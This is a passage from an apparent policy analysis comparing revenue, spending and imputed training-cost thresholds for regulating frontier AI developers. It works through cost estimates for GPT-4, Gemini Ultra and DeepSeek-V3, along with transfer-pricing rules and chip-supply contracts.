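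Such a trigger had supporters well before the bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that laws should cover companies and not models. Their sample statute covers any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development last year, or is due to do so this year. Covered research means work on models trained on broad data with the express or foreseeable aim of handling a wide range of intellectual tasks at roughly human level. They present the wording as an illustration, and say legislators could change the sum, count only spending on computing, or combine several tests.

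Much of their argument concerns the difficulty of defining training compute. Besides the disputes over synthetic data and failed runs, they ask whether running a model counts as training if it keeps learning after release. They warn that states may answer such questions differently, so that a model covered in one state isn't covered in another. That worry is stronger for countries, which have no shared courts to resolve the differences. They also argue that some dangers, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee, come from how a company operates, regardless of the size of any one model.

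A spending trigger is also hard to define, because someone must decide which engineers work on AI research and which on ordinary products. It also counts staff pay, which SB 1047 excluded. If two laboratories in different countries each spend $300 million on computing and employ 1,000 researchers, but one pays each researcher $800,000 and the other pays $150,000, their totals are $1.1 billion and $450 million. Only the better-paying laboratory crosses Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold.

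Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider the objection that a company could stay below the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests of banking law, and that evasion would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. This is persuasive inside the United States, but a treaty would need its own rules for related companies, and an inspector may know little about who owns a foreign company. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to the problem of dangerous capabilities spreading to developers behind the frontier.

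Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published on 7 July 2025, proposed disclosure rules that could apply at the state, federal or international level. Its example thresholds were annual revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Capital spending is a poor guide to a cloud company's own AI development, because the company buys most of its chips for its customers. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic (2026) dropped capital spending and raised the revenue figure. The framework covers developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic also proposed that an agency review the criteria at least annually.

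### What each measure has going for it

Imputed training cost is the only one of the three that is tied to a particular model. A treaty using it would still need an agreed price for every kind of chip.

Revenue is much easier to check than training cost. Companies already report it to investors and tax authorities, auditors examine it, and the global minimum tax gives governments practice in applying a revenue threshold across borders. Currency conversion errors also matter less, as long as the largest developers are far above the threshold. If the exchange rate were wrong by 30%, a $500 million threshold would misclassify only companies with true revenue between about $385 million and $650 million. But revenue measures commercial success rather than technical capability. A supermarket chain that trained one model above 10^26 operations would count as a large developer in New York, while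 a far more capable laboratory with no revenue would not.

Research spending is a better sign than revenue that a company is trying to build something powerful, and it rises earlier. But it's harder to audit because the accounts must separate AI work from everything else. Anthropic's "AI-derived revenue" measure has a similar weakness, because it's hard to say how much of a search engine's advertising income comes from AI.

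### A start-up, a corporate group and a state laboratory

The measures give different results for three imaginary developers. Each trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which costs $139 million on Clark's H100s without his allowance. The first is a start-up that has no sales yet and spends $1.2 billion a year on research, mostly investors' money. The second is a laboratory with no outside customers inside a group that has $100 billion in revenue and spends $2 billion a year on AI research. The third belongs to a government ministry. It has no sales, pays $150 million a year in salaries and uses the ministry's computers free of charge. The table assumes that each rule also applies to government bodies, although New York's law does not apply to them.

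| Rule | Start-up | Group laboratory | State laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, June 2025: compute cost over $100 million | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| RAISE Act, amended: revenue over $500 million | Lighter duties | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| Great American AI Act draft: revenue over $50 million, or $500 million for heavier duties | None | Full duties | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier: revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Outside the tier | Inside the tier | Outside the tier |
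| Ball and Ramakrishnan: research spending over $1 billion | Covered | Covered, if the group counts as one | Not covered |
| Anthropic, 2026: AI revenue over $500 million or research spending over $1 billion | Covered | Covered, if the group counts as one | Not covered |

Only the training-cost test that New York abandoned imposes the same duties on all three developers. It is based on the price of the computing used in training, regardless of a developer's revenue, its owners or what it paid.

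A revenue test comes too late for a start-up that spends heavily on training before it has much revenue. New York's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that trains its model in January 2027 and earns its first $500 million by December takes on the heavier duties only in 2028. The FRONTIER Act requires both revenue and spending, so it leaves such a start-up out of the large tier even if it spends $5 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover the start-up early because it counts planned spending. Anthropic's would also cover it, because either spending or revenue is enough.

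A revenue test works best for a laboratory that belongs to a larger corporate group, provided that the rule counts the whole group's revenue. New York's rule does this by including every company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares its controlling owner. What the parent charges the laboratory for using its chips then hardly matters, because the parent's outside sales are enough to exceed the threshold. A spending test would depend on that internal price unless it also covered the whole group. Neither test clearly covers a laboratory in which a cloud company holds a large minority stake, since an investor can supply most of the computing without controlling the developer.

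The state laboratory is the hardest case and probably the most important one for a treaty. The amended RAISE Act, like SB 1047, requires a developer to be a "person", meaning an individual or a nongovernmental organisation. It also exempts New York's accredited universities for academic research and the state's Empire AI consortium. A treaty could drop those exclusions, but the laboratory would still have no revenue. Treating its budget as revenue would help only if the government published the budget, and a military laboratory's might be secret. A spending test would also depend on published figures, and computers the laboratory gets for free would lower the reported total.

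State-owned companies create the opposite problem. New York's definition of an affiliate covers two companies under common control, and a government can be the common owner. Read literally, the definition would make a state-owned AI company with $5 million in sales a large developer because the same government owns an oil company. Where the state owns much of industry, nearly every state-owned AI company would cross the threshold, so the parties would have to agree on which companies belong to a state-owned group before they could add up its revenue.

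## GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra: one run, several prices, and chips a company supplies to itself

The training-cost test that New York abandoned treats a start-up, a corporate laboratory and a state laboratory alike only if regulators agree on how much each one's computing cost. That is hard even for well-known models. Estimates of the cost of training Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, include $30 million and $191 million, so the same run could fall below or above a $100 million threshold depending on the estimate used.

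The figures come from Stanford University and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) collected public information on 41 models whose training runs were among the ten largest when the models came out. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the price of the hardware and, separately, from what a cloud company would have charged to rent it. For four models, including Gemini Ultra and OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023), they also estimated the cost of the whole project.

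### Buying the hardware, using it up or renting it

The highest figure is usually the *acquisition cost*, the full purchase price of the hardware used for the run:

acquisition cost = number of chips × price per chip × 1.64 × 1.23

The factor of 1.64 covers the cost of the rest of the server, such as its memory and ordinary processors, and the factor of 1.23 covers the network that connects the servers. For Nvidia's A100 the study uses a more exact server factor, 1.66, so an A100 that sold for $15,000 in 2020 cost about $30,600 in a working cluster. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million.

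That hardware was still useful after the run ended. The *amortised cost* therefore counts only the value that the run used up:

amortised hardware cost = value per chip at the start of the run × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year. The authors assume that a chip loses 28% of its value each year because newer chips do the same work for less money. The 0.32 is the same decline written as a continuous rate. They then add the cost of electricity, which is the hardware's power draw multiplied by the hours and the local price, with an allowance for cooling. This method puts the cost of GPT-4 at $40 million, one-twentieth of the hardware's purchase price.

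The third method is Clark's calculation, chip-hours multiplied by a rental price. Cottier and colleagues used prices from the cloud company each developer was most likely to rent from, which meant Google Cloud for Google and Microsoft's Azure for OpenAI. They chose the rate for a three-year commitment because the quotes they requested from cloud companies were often well below the public list price. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) first published the results, $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra.

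The choice of method affects which of the two models ranks as more expensive, as well as the size of the figures. On amortised cost, GPT-4 cost a third more than Gemini Ultra. At cloud prices, Gemini Ultra cost almost two and a half times as much as GPT-4. A treaty meant to cover only the few most expensive projects could therefore cover different ones depending on the method. SB 1047 would have used cloud prices, so Gemini Ultra would have met its cost condition, but the bill still would not have covered the model because its training used fewer than 10^26 operations.

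Each method also gives developers a different way to lower the figure. A developer can halve its acquisition cost by using half as many chips for twice as long, without changing the model. This leaves the amortised cost the same, because the number of chip-hours doesn't change, but a developer can lower that cost by using older chips. By the formula, an hour on a new A100 costs about $1.13, and an hour on the same chip two years later costs $0.59.

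That fall is less of a loophole than it looks. Old chips need more hours for the same work, and the study's depreciation rate is based on how fast chips improve, so the extra hours roughly cancel out the fall. This is an advantage for a treaty, because developers with old or new chips would face similar hardware costs for the same number of operations, provided they had paid the same prices when the chips were new.

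Company accounts alone would not produce that result. A company might spread the price of its chips evenly over five years, charging 20% to each. The study's formula would charge 32% in the first year and about 17% after two years. The parties would have to agree on one rule, though the exact rate matters fairly little. When Cottier and colleagues tried depreciation rates at either end of the plausible range, their estimates changed by 15% or less on average.

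They recommend the amortised method for frontier models wherever the data allow it, because most frontier developers own their chips or have private deals, and public rental prices overstate what those developers pay. That is the right choice for an economist who wants to know what OpenAI spent, but a regulator might prefer cloud prices, which are public and don't depend on who owns the chips.

### Adding experiments and staff

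Neither method counts the work around the final run. The study's fullest measure does:

development cost = (cost of computing for the final run × an allowance for experiments) + staff pay

The allowance for failed attempts, smaller test models and later fine-tuning ranges from 1.2 to 4, with a middle value of 2.2. To estimate staff costs, the authors counted the people credited in each model's paper (284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini) and guessed how much of their time each had spent on it. They put typical pay at about $330,000 a year, including shares in the company.

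On this measure, the hardware for the whole GPT-4 project cost $90 million. Hardware made up between 47% and 64% of the total for the four projects studied, which implies a total for GPT-4 of roughly $140 million to $190 million. So GPT-4 is also on both sides of a $100 million line, with its final run below the line at amortised or cloud prices and the whole project above it.

Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the four totals, or 19% to 33% without their shares. Shares would be awkward to count in a treaty, because a ministry's laboratory doesn't grant any and a private start-up's have no market price. The paper says more evidence is needed before recommending this method as the default. Even this method leaves out the cost of training data and data centre buildings.

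### How wrong the estimates could be

Cottier and colleagues give their uncertainty as multiples of each estimate, and the table uses these to show ranges for the two models. They give no range for the cloud prices.

| Model and method | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, amortised hardware and energy | $40 million | $12 million to $160 million |
| GPT-4, cloud price | $78 million | |
| GPT-4, purchase of the hardware | $800 million | $400 million to $1.6 billion |
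| Gemini Ultra, amortised hardware and energy | $30 million | $6 million to $150 million |
| Gemini Ultra, cloud price | $191 million | |

Even a regulator that had chosen the amortised method could not have been sure from public information that either run cost less than $100 million.

The authors could check their methods against only two models whose developers had published both the hardware and the cost. OPT-175B, a language model from Meta, cost about $1.98 million according to its developers' log, which is closer to the cloud estimate of $1.5 million than to the amortised estimate of $0.7 million. The final run of BLOOM, a model from an international research project, probably cost about $1.2 million, which is closer to the amortised estimate of $0.8 million than to the cloud estimate of $2 million. Two small models that favour different methods are weak evidence about runs that cost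 fifty times more.

A law that required disclosure would remove some of the uncertainty. Outsiders' estimates of a run's chip-hours can be off by a factor of three, but the developer has the exact number in its logs. The price of the chips is harder to determine, particularly for Google, which supplies its own.

Google trained Gemini Ultra on AI chips it designs itself, called *tensor processing units* or TPUs. At the time of the study, customers could rent some TPUs through Google's cloud, but Google had never sold one. Because there was no purchase price, Cottier and colleagues made two estimates for the TPU v4, which Google released in 2021.

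The low estimate for the TPU starts from the cost of manufacturing Nvidia's H100 with its server, about $8,665. Scaling this down to the TPU's performance, adjusting for its earlier date and removing the server leaves $2,203. This omits Google's research spending, the effect of its smaller production runs and the cost of designing the chip with Broadcom, an American chip company. The high estimate, $12,119, is the price of a comparable Nvidia chip scaled by performance, so it includes Nvidia's profit on each sale.

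The high estimate is five and a half times the low one. The authors used the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is $5,176. This is a reasonable compromise, but it isn't based on an actual transaction. Amortised hardware cost rises in proportion to the price of the chip, so a run that costs $30 million at the middle figure would cost about $13 million at the low one and $70 million at the high one, excluding energy.

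Google knows what it pays to manufacture a TPU, so it could replace the low estimate with the actual figure. Someone would still have to decide how much of the design cost to assign to each chip, and whether a laboratory inside Google should pay a profit margin to the part of Google that makes the chips.

### The arm's-length principle

Tax authorities have faced that last question for decades. A group with companies in two countries can move its profit to the country with the lower tax rate by adjusting what one company charges the other. To prevent this, most tax treaties copy a rule from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries. Under Article 9 of its model treaty, a government may tax a company on the profit it would have made if it had dealt with its sister companies at arm's length, as unrelated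 companies would. The OECD (2022) explains how to calculate that profit in its *Transfer Pricing Guidelines*.

The guidelines describe five methods. The last column of the table shows how each applies to an hour of TPU time that Google supplies to its own laboratory.

| Method | How a tax authority finds the price | What it would need for a TPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable uncontrolled price | It looks up the price in a similar deal between unrelated companies | A rental to an outside customer on similar terms |
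| Resale price | It takes the price at which the buyer resells the goods and subtracts a normal gross margin | An outside resale, which doesn't happen when a laboratory uses the hours itself |
| Cost plus | It adds a normal mark-up to the supplier's costs | Google's costs, and the mark-ups of independent suppliers |
| Transactional net margin | It compares one company's net profit with that of independent companies doing similar work | Accounts of an independent company that supplies AI chips in the same way |
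| Profit split | It divides the joint profit as independent partners would have | The profit from the model, which nobody knows when training starts |

When several methods are equally reliable, the OECD prefers the comparable uncontrolled price. An outside deal counts as comparable if no difference between it and the internal deal would materially affect the price, or if the authority can adjust for the difference fairly accurately. In the OECD's example, a company sells 1,000 tons of a product to a sister company at $80 a ton and 500 tons to an outsider at $100 a ton. The lower price may be a fair discount for a larger order, so the authority should find out what discounts are typical in that market.

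Google could have made the same argument about Gemini Ultra. Its cloud customers rented far fewer TPUs than the run needed, and the price they paid helped cover Google's sales staff, customer support and idle machines. The $191 million estimate already includes the discount for a three-year commitment, so Google would have needed a further discount of about 48% to get below $100 million. A tax authority would look for similar contracts to judge whether that is reasonable for such a large order.

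The cost-plus method starts with Google's own costs and adds a mark-up. If those costs were the study's $30 million, the mark-up would have to exceed 230% before the run reached $100 million. Google's real costs were probably higher, because the estimate omits the buildings and their staff, but the run could easily have stayed below $100 million. Two recognised methods could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether Google had any duties. The OECD prefers outside prices, which would favour the higher figure, but only if the outside deals were similar enough.

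The OECD admits that some cases have no good comparison. Companies in the same group may make deals that unrelated companies never make with each other, and in an industry where most firms make their own supplies, there may be no independent firms to compare them with. The OECD also says that transfer pricing "is not an exact science". Tax officials can tolerate this imprecision more easily than a treaty inspector could. If they set a price 20% too high, the tax bill is somewhat wrong, and the two governments can settle on a figure in between. Under a cost trigger, the same error can determine whether a developer has any duties.

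Governments may also have less reason to check internal prices under a cost trigger than they do for tax. When a chip company in Ireland charges a sister laboratory in France, a higher price moves taxable profit from France to Ireland, so each government has a reason to check the other's figure. Under a cost trigger, the developer wants a low price, and its own government may want one too. If a single company in one country owns both the laboratory and the chips, there may be no internal price to check.

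Timing is another difficulty, since tax authorities often examine a price years after the deal, whereas some duties under SB 1047 would have begun before training. It would help to borrow the *advance pricing arrangement* from tax practice, in which a company and the tax authorities agree beforehand on how to set its internal prices. A treaty body could agree a price per TPU-hour with Google each year, before any run started.

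A treaty could instead apply one fixed formula to everybody. OECD members have rejected the equivalent in taxation, which would divide each multinational group's worldwide profit among countries by a formula using factors such as sales, payroll and assets. They expect every government would push for the weights that raise its own revenue. A formula for pricing chips might be easier to negotiate because less money would depend on it. But the parties would be military rivals, and OECD members doubted that even friendlier governments could agree.

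### Outside prices in 2026

The arm's-length method has become more practical since Gemini Ultra, because Google now sells TPUs as well as renting them out. *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* (Tom's Hardware) describes the first sales to outside customers. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, July 2026) reported that Google was still keeping most of the chips for itself.

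According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Google's TPU Moment*, Oracle will rent out Google's eighth-generation TPUs from 2027, making it the first large cloud company other than Google to offer them. An inspector could then compare the price Google used for its own laboratory with Oracle's price, which Google would not control. The comparison would still need adjusting for the size of the order.

Large outside sales also make manipulating the price expensive. Parekh cites an analyst's estimate that TPU sales will reach $138 billion in 2028. If Google cut its outside prices by 10% to make its own training look cheaper, it would give up nearly $14 billion, probably far more than the treaty duties would cost it.

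The main obstacle is secrecy. Alphabet, Google's parent company, doesn't publish a separate figure for TPU sales. Anthropic leases TPU systems through Broadcom and had to file the contracts when it prepared to go public in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the company had blacked out the prices per pod, a block of connected chips. US securities rules let companies redact information that they treat as confidential and that is not material to investors. A treaty inspector would need the right to read the full contracts, as tax authorities often can for domestic companies.

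### When the supplier is also an investor

Anthropic's contracts have a second problem, because several of its suppliers also own part of it. Amazon's stake was worth about $74 billion on paper in the spring, and Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over ten years, according to Fortune (2026). Google is also both an investor and a supplier. The filings don't show that either company charges Anthropic less than other customers, but a supplier that also invests can charge less for computing in exchange for cheaper shares, or charge more for computing and pay more for the shares.

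Suppose a cloud company agrees to buy $1 billion of a laboratory's shares and to rent it 300 million chip-hours at $1.50 an hour, when the market rate is $2. The laboratory saves $150 million and in return gives the investor more shares for the same $1 billion. The laboratory's invoices are genuine and would pass an audit, but they understate the cost of the computing by a quarter. An investor could also charge $2.50 an hour and pay more for the shares, perhaps to increase its reported cloud sales.

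Credit terms can have the same effect. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes (promises to pay later) from Anthropic in place of cash for chip rent, Rijo reports. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. If a note for $100 of rent ran for five years, the debt would grow to $156. For a company that would have to pay 12% to borrow elsewhere, promising $156 in five years is equivalent to paying about $86 today, a 14% discount that doesn't appear on the invoice. The true price therefore depends on a judgement about the rate at which Anthropic could have borrowed elsewhere.

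The price of a chip-hour is also ambiguous when a customer must pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion on such terms. If a laboratory pays $2 billion for a billion chip-hours and uses 800 million of them, the price is $2 per hour bought but $2.50 per hour used.

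Checking both parties' accounts would be of limited help. The financial newsletter *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with filings by its suppliers, investors and hosts. It found 18 business ties, of which only four appeared by name on both sides. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes also differed by $15.7 billion. Both companies report to the same American regulator, whereas a treaty inspector would often have to compare accounts from two countries with different rules.

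Tax rules might not treat these deals as internal. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its "strategic business partners" mostly hold non-voting shares, so they have little formal control. Depending on national law, a tax authority might treat the contracts as deals between independent companies and use them as the standard for judging others. That would be a mistake for a cost trigger, at least until someone had examined the investment agreements alongside the supply contracts.

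### SpaceX's own clusters

SpaceX is a better comparison. In early 2026 it bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, with shares. Like Google, it now owns both the laboratory and the hardware, so it need not bill the laboratory for computing. SpaceX spent $7.72 billion on AI infrastructure in the first three months of the year, according to Futurum's *SpaceX S-1* (2026), but that figure covers data centres and chips for all purposes and doesn't show the cost of any one model.

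But SpaceX also rents capacity to an outsider. According to the company's share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing at two clusters, Colossus and Colossus II. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II at the time. The seller, site and period are therefore the same for the outside customer as for SpaceX's own model, which is about as close a match as the OECD's rules could require. Anthropic is a competitor, so it had strong reason to bargain over the price, and its own prospectus also mentions the deal.

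The price per chip-hour depends on how many chips Anthropic gets, which is unknown. A fee of $1.25 billion a month works out at $1.71 million an hour. If that bought 500,000 H100s, the price would be $3.42 per chip-hour, and Clark's run of 10^26 operations would cost $119 million. If it bought 800,000, the price would be $2.14 and the run would cost $74 million. An inspector with access to the contract could quickly find the number of chips, but the clusters may contain several types, and the fee would then have to be divided among them.

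Some adjustment would still be necessary. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, which normally raises the price of computing, while the size of the order normally lowers it. SpaceX may also have wanted to fill unused capacity, since its AI business lost $2.469 billion in a single quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* (2026). An inspector could estimate these effects from other contracts, and the effects are much smaller than the sixfold gap between the two prices for Gemini Ultra.

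These comparisons work only while companies choose to trade with outsiders. If a company or government designed its own chips and used all of them itself, an inspector would have no outside trade to compare. The inspector could then use the method behind the study's high estimate for the TPU, which takes the price of the most similar chip on the market and scales it by performance. But the cost trigger would then be little more than a compute trigger for that developer, because the price would be based on performance.

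## DeepSeek-V3: a Chinese training run stated in US dollars

DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, reported in December 2024 that training its language model DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.576 million. By the company's own tests, the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. A run would have to cost about eighteen times as much to reach a $100 million threshold. Critics called the figure far too low, but most were measuring something else, such as the price of all the company's hardware. A treaty would have to specify which measure to use and how to convert a Chinese developer's costs from yuan to dollars.

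### What DeepSeek counted

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the cost of the training run by multiplying its chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. They calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data with each other more slowly.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, in which the model learns from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
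| Context extension, which lets it handle longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns it into an assistant | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training took about 54 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so the $5.576 million is an imputed cost, like the one in SB 1047, rather than an amount it paid.

The number of chip-hours DeepSeek reported is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for training to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, 10% fewer than DeepSeek reported. Its predicted cost is $2.9 million, slightly more than half of DeepSeek's figure, because it assumes about $1.16 per chip-hour.

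DeepSeek states that its cost figure leaves out earlier research and *ablation experiments*, which remove or change one part of a design to see what difference it makes. The figure also leaves out staff pay and the cost of data. There were no failed stretches of training to leave out, because DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model, so Clark's 50% allowance for mishaps would have overstated the cost of this run.

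The number of operations takes a little more work. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025) suggested estimating training compute as six times the active parameters times the number of tokens, which for V3 gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold. (Anyone who put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would get 6 × 10^25 and conclude that V3 was well over the threshold, so FLOP counts also depend on convention.)

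By this estimate, each of DeepSeek's chips did about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, less than half of what Clark assumed for an H100. The slower connections between H800s probably explain part of the gap. At that speed and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $162 million, compared with Clark's $69 million. DeepSeek would reach a $100 million trigger at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and Clark's H100 developer at 1.4 × 10^26, even though both pay the same rent per chip.

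### R1 and the company's hardware

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons at length before it answers, but didn't publish its cost. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, argued that DeepSeek withheld the cost deliberately, because disclosing the amount of computing would reveal that the company had more chips than people thought.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper published in Nature that September, gave R1's cost as $294,000 in its supplementary material, again assuming $2 per chip-hour. This was the first time the cost had been disclosed, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks the total into 101,000 chip-hours for a first version called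 R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training examples and 41,000 for R1 itself. DeepSeek left out preparatory experiments with a smaller model on older A100 chips. V3 and R1 together come to $5.87 million.

Patel and colleagues, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that all of DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. They believe that DeepSeek and High-Flyer share about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s, and use them for trading and serving customers as well as for research. They refer readers to a chip database the firm sells and don't show the calculation, so outsiders can't easily check it. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates* quotes the same estimate as about $1.3 billion. Other outside estimates for V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek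 says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

The $1.6 billion and $5.6 million figures are consistent. V3's 2,048 chips were about 4% of the 50,000. The larger estimate works out at $32,000 per chip, servers included, so the hardware for the V3 run would have cost about $66 million to buy. The run used up about $3.3 million of that value, before electricity, by the formula Cottier and colleagues used for GPT-4. That average is only a rough guide to what an H800 cost, but the price would have to exceed $48,000 for 2,048 chips to cost $100 million.

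### Which spending should count

Casper and colleagues would have a developer count all the technical costs of a project. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* recommends a much narrower count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) fall in between. The Forum and the Commission wrote their rules for FLOP, but a treaty could apply the same rules to chip-hours and multiply by a price.

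| Item | Casper and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model that the developer discards | Count | Leave out | Leave out if only the staff's knowledge carries over |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Count | No specific rule | Leave out |
| Using a model to generate training data | Count | No specific rule | Count, including rejected samples, unless the data are public |
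| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | Count | Leave out | Leave out |
| Safety testing | Leave out if it only reduces risks to society | No specific rule | Leave out if it is purely diagnostic |
| Staff and hardware purchases | Leave out | Outside a FLOP count | Outside a FLOP count |
| Precision | Reasonable estimates in an itemised report | Approximations under 5% | Within 30% |

The European Commission's rules became more lenient between the April 2025 draft and the final text. The draft accepted errors of less than 5% and had no explicit rule on training a teacher model. The final version allows an error of 30% and explicitly exempts teacher models. If a treaty adopted the 30% margin for a $100 million trigger, a developer that honestly estimated its cost at $80 million might have spent $104 million.

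The rules differ even on fairly ordinary experiments. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open American model, describes a test of four learning rates (settings for how fast a model changes during training), each on 256 chips for 36 hours. The test took about 37,000 chip-hours, three-quarters of them on settings the developers didn't use. Casper and colleagues would count all of it, while the Forum, and probably the Commission, would leave out the three unused versions.

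For a whole company the difference is much larger. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research computing that went into the final runs of released models. It was 9.6% at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. If V3's $5.576 million were a similar share of the research behind it, the total would be between $25 million and $58 million. This is a crude extrapolation, since some of that research serves later models. Denain and Wu also note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the same spending on experiments buys fewer operations.

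Even Casper and colleagues treat basic research as a grey area, because a company may use one technique in many models. They would leave the developer to justify its choices in the itemised report.

Exempting the cost of training a teacher model gives developers an obvious way to avoid a trigger. A company could spend $95 million on a large model that it never releases and $10 million on a smaller one that learns from its answers. Under the Commission's rule, each model stays below $100 million, although the company spent $105 million to get the second one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) discusses distillation as one way around compute thresholds. Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training toward the smaller model's total.

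But they would exempt models that a developer obtains free from someone else. Anyone can download DeepSeek's R1, so a company in another country could use it as a teacher and count none of R1's training cost. For DeepSeek itself, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might still count any model it had released within about six months before the new project began. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model to avoid counting its cost.

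None of the three sets of rules counts wages, which are a large expense for DeepSeek. Patel and colleagues estimate that it has about 150 staff and report alleged offers of more than $1.3 million to promising candidates. If average pay were only $200,000, the yearly payroll would be $30 million, more than five times the stated cost of V3. DeepSeek also used human annotators to check some of its training examples, which Casper and colleagues would count as a data cost.

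The table applies several of these measures to DeepSeek.

| What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value that the V3 run used up, before electricity | $3.3 million |
| V3's chip-hours at $2 | $5.6 million |
| V3 and R1 at $2 | $5.9 million |
| V3 with a proportionate share of research computing | $25 million to $58 million |
| Purchase of the 2,048 chips and their servers | $66 million |
| All of DeepSeek's servers | $1.6 billion |

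Only the last figure exceeds $100 million, and it applies to the company rather than the model. A $100 million training-cost trigger would have missed V3 under any of the counting rules, but a trigger based on a company's total hardware spending would probably have covered DeepSeek.

### Did V3 depend on R1?

Casper and colleagues use V3 as their main example of misleading accounts. In the February 2025 version of their paper, they wrote that V3's development was reported "to heavily feature distillation" from R1, a more powerful model. Since DeepSeek had not counted the cost of training R1, they concluded that V3's true cost was much greater than $6 million.

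DeepSeek's own account supports part of this. For mathematics, coding and logic, the company used an internal version of R1 to write answers. It trained specialist models on a mix of these answers and ordinary ones, then used the specialists to generate training examples for V3 and kept the best. For other subjects, it generated examples with an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, and had people check them. DeepSeek credits distillation for V3's strong scores in mathematics and coding.

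The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report measured the effect of distillation on V2.5 instead of V3. Training on the distilled data raised V2.5's score from 74.6% to 83.2% on a set of mathematics problems and from 31.1% to 37.4% on a coding test. The mathematics answers also became about twice as long.

However, this all happened in post-training, which took 5,000 of the 2,788,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek reports no role for R1 in pre-training and describes V3 as the strongest open model of its kind even before post-training. "Heavily" is fair for V3's ability in mathematics and code but an exaggeration for the model as a whole.

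The argument about cost is even weaker. R1's published $294,000 would add only 5% to V3's total. The teacher was an unpublished version of R1, so its cost may have been different. If DeepSeek built it on V3's pre-trained model, as it did with the published R1, the largest part of the cost is already in the $5.576 million, but if it used an older model, a full count would also have to include that model's training.

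DeepSeek may also have counted post-training narrowly. It reports 5,000 chip-hours for post-training, less than a seventh of what Olmo 3's developers used to choose one learning rate. Creating examples for R1 took another 5,000. DeepSeek says its total covers only the "official training" of V3, which may well exclude the hours used by the specialists and R1 to write examples, including the rejected ones. The Commission would count those hours. Casper and colleagues are probably right that V3 cost much more than $6 million to develop, but mainly because of the experiments.

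### What a chip-hour costs in China

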